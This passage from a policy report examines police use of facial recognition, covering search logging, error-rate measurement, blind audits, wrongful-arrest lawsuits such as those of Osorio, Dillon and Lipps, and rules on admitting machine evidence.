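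Detroit's rules would have prevented the second search, because arson is not on the list. Kidnapping isn't either, although a quick identification in a kidnapping could save a life. The city's 2020 requests included both crimes. Detectives could still search if the kidnapper had also committed a listed crime, such as aggravated assault, but a list of offences will always exclude some cases in which a search would be justified. A short list with a documented exception for danger to life would exclude fewer of these cases.

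Restrictions also raise objections about delay and cost. Michigan State Police argue that banning the technology would force examiners to compare images by hand, "resulting in lengthy, inefficient, and costly investigations". Conditions on use are much less restrictive than a ban, but they can have some of the same effects. An English force bought phone extraction equipment for its digital media investigators, but the equipment went unused, partly because of accreditation rules.

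A second review of each face search takes fairly little time. If a department ran 26,000 searches a year, as the NYPD's unit reportedly does, and a second person spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 4,300 hours, or a year's work for two or three people. Better operators can also save detectives time. In the invented example, Operator B produced 45 more right names and 205 fewer wrong ones than Operator A from 1,000 searches. If ruling out a wrong name takes two hours, choosing B over A saves 410 hours.

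Urgent cases need a faster procedure that keeps the most important safeguards. A force could have two tested operators on call at all hours, let them search before the paperwork is complete, and require a supervisor to review the search the next day. Officers could act on a possible match at once by checking where the person is or telephoning them, but they would still need independent evidence before making an arrest.

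The most serious objection to restricting access is that officers who find the official route too slow will go around it. Staff at three federal agencies used free trials without telling headquarters. In Maryland, a bank investigator got Kimberlee Williams's name from an email list. But these cases happened where official rules were weak or missing, so loosening the rules elsewhere would not obviously prevent similar ones. Offering a fast service with a few good operators, as the Marshals Service does, and blocking other accounts would help more. A force should also publish how long requests take and how many it refuses, since long waits or frequent refusals would show where officers have a reason to go around the official route.

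## Recording errors and assigning responsibility

A police force can check whether operators followed its rules only if it has a record of what they did. If police arrest the wrong person, an auditor or defence lawyer can use the same record to work out why. Officers have to make the record while the result still looks right, before anyone knows which details will matter.

### What to record

The software should save as much as possible by itself, because busy operators leave forms blank. No operator should be able to delete or change an entry.

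| Record | Example of what it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Input: the original picture, sample or file, and every edited version | The picture came from a fake identity card |
| Settings: software version, threshold, database, date range | The operator lowered the threshold until a face appeared |
| Full output: every candidate and score, including searches that found nobody | Another candidate scored almost as high |
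| The operator's first judgement and any later change | The operator accepted a face only after seeing its score |
| Approval: who approved the next step, and what they saw | A supervisor signed without seeing the probe image |
| Disclosure: what the judge, prosecutor and defence received, and when | The warrant application left out the search |

Recording searches that found nobody matters because operators can try again. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, 27 of every 1,000 searches for someone who was not in the database returned a stranger at a threshold of 0.80. If an operator tried five edited versions of a picture and the results were independent, the chance of at least one search returning a stranger would be about 13%. A reviewer who saw only the search that returned a match would not know about the failed ones.

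An officer using a drug kit can photograph the pouch beside the colour chart so that someone else can check the reading. These photographs might have exposed the misread kits in Hillsborough County much sooner.

A complete log also intrudes on privacy, since a candidate list is mostly photographs of people whom nobody suspects. A force can let only auditors and the lawyers in the case see the log. Deleting the lists quickly would be a mistake, because wrongful arrests can take years to discover.

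### A search recorded as a recognition

Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a missing record can hide the cause of an error. Police in two Maryland counties heard only that somebody had "recognized" her, not that her name came from a face search. The word suggested that this person knew her, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. Detectives also had no reason to ask for the probe image, the score or the other candidates.

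When prosecutors dropped the last charges, the jail released her in mid-December, halfway across the country from home, with no phone or money. She lost her job because of the arrest, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*.

Police reports can obscure a search in a similar way. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* gives the example of police writing that officers identified a vehicle after reviewing footage, when software identified it. The defence then challenges later evidence, such as a confession, without knowing that it could also have challenged the identification.

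Failing to disclose a search can also damage the prosecution. Police in an Ohio murder case did not mention their facial recognition search when they applied for a warrant to search the home of the suspect, Tolbert. There they found a gun they claimed was the murder weapon. The trial judge excluded the evidence because of the omission, and prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

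### What the defence can obtain

US prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*. The other faces on a facial recognition candidate list may qualify, since one of them could be the culprit, but courts differ on how easily a defendant can get the list.

Willie Allen Lynch sought the other photographs that the Jacksonville search had returned. In 2018 a Florida appeals court ruled against him, partly because he could not show that the people in them resembled him, which would have been difficult to do without the photographs. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the software, its error rates and the search that had produced the defendant's name.

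In England and Wales, the prosecution must disclose unused material that might reasonably undermine its case or help the defence. A weak score or a closer candidate could meet that test, but the prosecution can disclose it only if the officer responsible for disclosure knows about it. A force should therefore send the search log to the prosecutor whenever a search contributed to a case.

### Why forces rarely know their error rate

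Police forces learn of some errors through complaints and lawsuits, but many errors lead to neither. A count of dropped charges does not separate cases in which police had the wrong person from those dropped for other reasons, such as a witness moving away. A guilty plea usually ends the inquiry, and the force counts the crime as solved.

Expunging a case (erasing it from the record) can help clear someone's name, but it can also remove the evidence of a mistake. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes an innocent 38-year-old man, whom she calls Nick, caught up in an investigation by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived. Nick has good reason to want every copy deleted. A police force can delete them all and still learn from the error if it first records the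 details, without his name, in a separate register.

In an invented example, a police force makes 200 arrests that began with a face search, and 20 of the people arrested are innocent. Prosecutors drop 12 of those 20 cases without recording why, five people plead guilty to a lesser charge, and three make successful complaints. If the force counted only the successful complaints as errors, it would report an error rate of 1.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

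Suppose an outside reviewer re-examines a random 50 of the 200 files and finds five innocent people. The reviewer could only estimate the rate as between 3% and 22%, but the force would know that 1.5% was too low.

A case file will usually show whether police had any evidence independent of the match, even when it doesn't show whether the person was innocent. An arrest without such evidence is a failure, whether or not the person turns out to be guilty.

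### Retesting and blind audits

Harris County learned of its 212 mistaken guilty pleas because Houston's laboratory kept testing samples from closed cases. ProPublica reported that Amy Albritton pleaded guilty in Houston in 2010, within days of a colour test on a crumb from her car. The next year the laboratory found no controlled substance in the sample, but she did not learn of the result for years. A laboratory that retests samples should therefore have to notify the defence lawyer and the officer as well as the prosecutor, and someone should be responsible for finding the defendant.

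Retesting a sample of cases is enough to measure an error rate but not to correct all the errors. If 37 of 1,000 guilty pleas involved no illegal drug, testing a random 100 would find about four of them, and the other 33 or so people would remain convicted.

No laboratory routinely retests face searches, so a force has to create test cases with known answers. In a blind audit, a quality manager invents a case number and a requesting officer, then submits a realistic still of a volunteer. The manager decides beforehand whether to put another photograph of the volunteer in the database. The unit handles the request like any other, so the audit tests the supervisor's approval as well as the operator's judgement. The manager steps in before a detective can act on the result.

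Ten such requests a month would give 120 a year. If the unit named the wrong person in 24 of them, its error rate would probably be between 13% and 28%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem but too wide to show a small change from one year to the next.

### Who may have to answer

People wrongly arrested by US police often sue under Section 1983, a federal law that allows claims against officials who violate constitutional rights. The officer is only one possible defendant.

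| Possible defendant | What they control | What the claimant generally has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The checks before an arrest and the warrant application | The officer lacked probable cause, or misled the judge |
| Supervisor | Approval and oversight | The supervisor's own conduct contributed, since rank alone is not enough |
| City or police agency | Rules, training and choice of tool | A policy, custom or deliberate failure to train caused the violation |
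| Agency that runs a shared system | The search and the information it passes on | Its own staff or policies caused the violation |
| Vendor | The software, its default settings and the claims made for it | Usually a defective product or a misleading claim under state law |

Qualified immunity often protects individual officials, who do not have to pay damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. Cities do not have this protection, but proving that a city policy caused the arrest can be harder than proving that an officer made a mistake.

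When a claimant says that an officer left facts out of a warrant application, the court typically adds them and decides whether the complete application would still have shown probable cause. The claimant must also show that the omission was deliberate or reckless. Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* argues that no reasonable judge would have signed the warrant if the application had included everything the officer left out.

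One arrest may involve several agencies. In Angela Lipps's case, West Fargo police ran the search and a Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, requested the warrant. She is suing Heck and the city of Fargo, but ABC News reports that her suit does not accuse him of using the software himself. Her claim depends on what he did with the result and on how the city trained and supervised its officers.

A company may also run the search. Jason Killinger, a truck driver, is suing the city of Reno, Nevada, over his 2023 detention at a casino after an AI system reported a "100% match". A federal judge has since allowed the case to expand, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*.

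No software vendor is a defendant in the Dillon or Lipps suits. Vendors can point out that they sold a tool for generating leads, and that officers broke the rules for using it. In the EU, a product liability directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property. Time in custody is not in itself a ground for a claim.

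### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether a detective could be sued for relying on a face match alone. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Under the department's policy, a match was only an investigative lead.

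Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit and denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. According to ID Tech, the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

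At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge generally assumes that the claimant's version of the facts is true, so Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer had nothing but the match. Kilmer can raise immunity again once the evidence has been gathered, and he can usually appeal the denial of immunity before trial. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. A judge could treat a witness's choice from a lineup as independent evidence, even though it may only repeat the software's mistake. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, and defining corroboration would make such a law much more useful.

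### The other lawsuits

In 2025, a judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit officer who prepared her arrest warrant. The officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

An officer who never looks for an alibi has nothing to leave out of the warrant application, which gives officers a reason not to look. The officer in Dillon's case telephoned him and ran a plate search, and those checks now help Dillon's lawyers. Forces can reduce the problem by requiring officers to record which checks they made before every arrest, so that a missing check also counts against them.

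Dillon sued on 10 June 2026. The defendants are the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and two Florida sheriffs, according to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* (2026). He is seeking damages and changes to police policy, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. A court order to change policy could protect other people, as the Detroit settlement may have done, but damages paid to one man might not.

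Lipps sued in September 2026 for $10 million. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing it again, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The former police chief publicly admitted, among other things, that officers should not have used the face recognition tool. These admissions may help her, but she still has to prove that the errors violated her constitutional rights.

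Alvi Choudhury has sought damages in England, but his case has not produced a judgment. English law is more favourable to him than US law in some ways. Police must show that the arresting officer reasonably suspected the person and reasonably believed that the arrest was necessary. The chief constable is liable for unlawful acts by the force's officers, and there is no equivalent of qualified immunity. But reasonable suspicion is a low bar, and officers may base it on information from another force.

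### Whether the officer is the right person to blame

Police forces and vendors often defend these tools by saying that a human makes the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the human closest to a failure, even one who had little control over it. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

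One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

When a detective receives a name and "a 93% match", someone else has chosen the picture, the database and the threshold, and the detective may never have seen the other candidates. Untrained people can't reliably reject close look-alikes even when they try.

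Defenders of the technology reply that officers ignored clear instructions. Jacksonville Beach and Florence both had rules that allowed matches to be used only as investigative leads. Detroit's police chief at the time of Robert Williams's arrest called the detective's work "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work", according to Williams's *First Amended Complaint*.

The reply is convincing where the missed check required no knowledge of the software. The officer who arrested Dillon did not need to understand a similarity score to follow up the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer, or to tell the judge about it. But he could not have known how other candidates scored unless the search unit told him, and the order he worked under did not explain what corroboration meant.

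Whoever could have prevented a mistake with the information and authority they had should be responsible for it. On Dillon's account, the officer would be responsible for the warrant application, the search unit for sending a score without context, and the agency for a vague order. If officers repeatedly ignore a rule and no supervisor reacts, the agency is responsible for that as well.

### Rules of evidence

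Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever calls an expert witness must show that the testimony is probably based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine output offered without an expert, except output from simple scientific instruments. Some critics fear that the new rule would encourage lawyers to offer machine output without a witness whom the other side can question.

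The committee that drafts the rules published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. Any final version must also go through the Supreme Court and Congress, so it can't take effect before December 2027.

Courts can already exclude unreliable output. In a Washington state murder case, *State v. Puloka* (2024), the judge refused to admit a video that the defence had enhanced with AI, partly because forensic video analysts did not accept the method.

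Rule 707 would probably prevent few wrongful arrests, because the rules of evidence generally do not apply to warrant applications or grand juries, and a guilty plea avoids a trial. It could matter more when prosecutors want to show a jury a DNA profile from a rapid machine or the result of a drug scan. Lawyers would then have to argue whether a scanner that relies on a trained model is a simple instrument.

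English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before 2000 the prosecution had to show that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement. The Post Office went on to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches, using records from its faulty Horizon accounting software, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed many of the convictions. Between January and April 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption, including whether to change it.

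The presumption disadvantages defendants because the records that could reveal a fault usually belong to the police or the vendor. It also covers only whether the computer worked, not whether its result was right. A face search can run as designed and return a look-alike, and a working phone kiosk can miss messages in an app it does not support.
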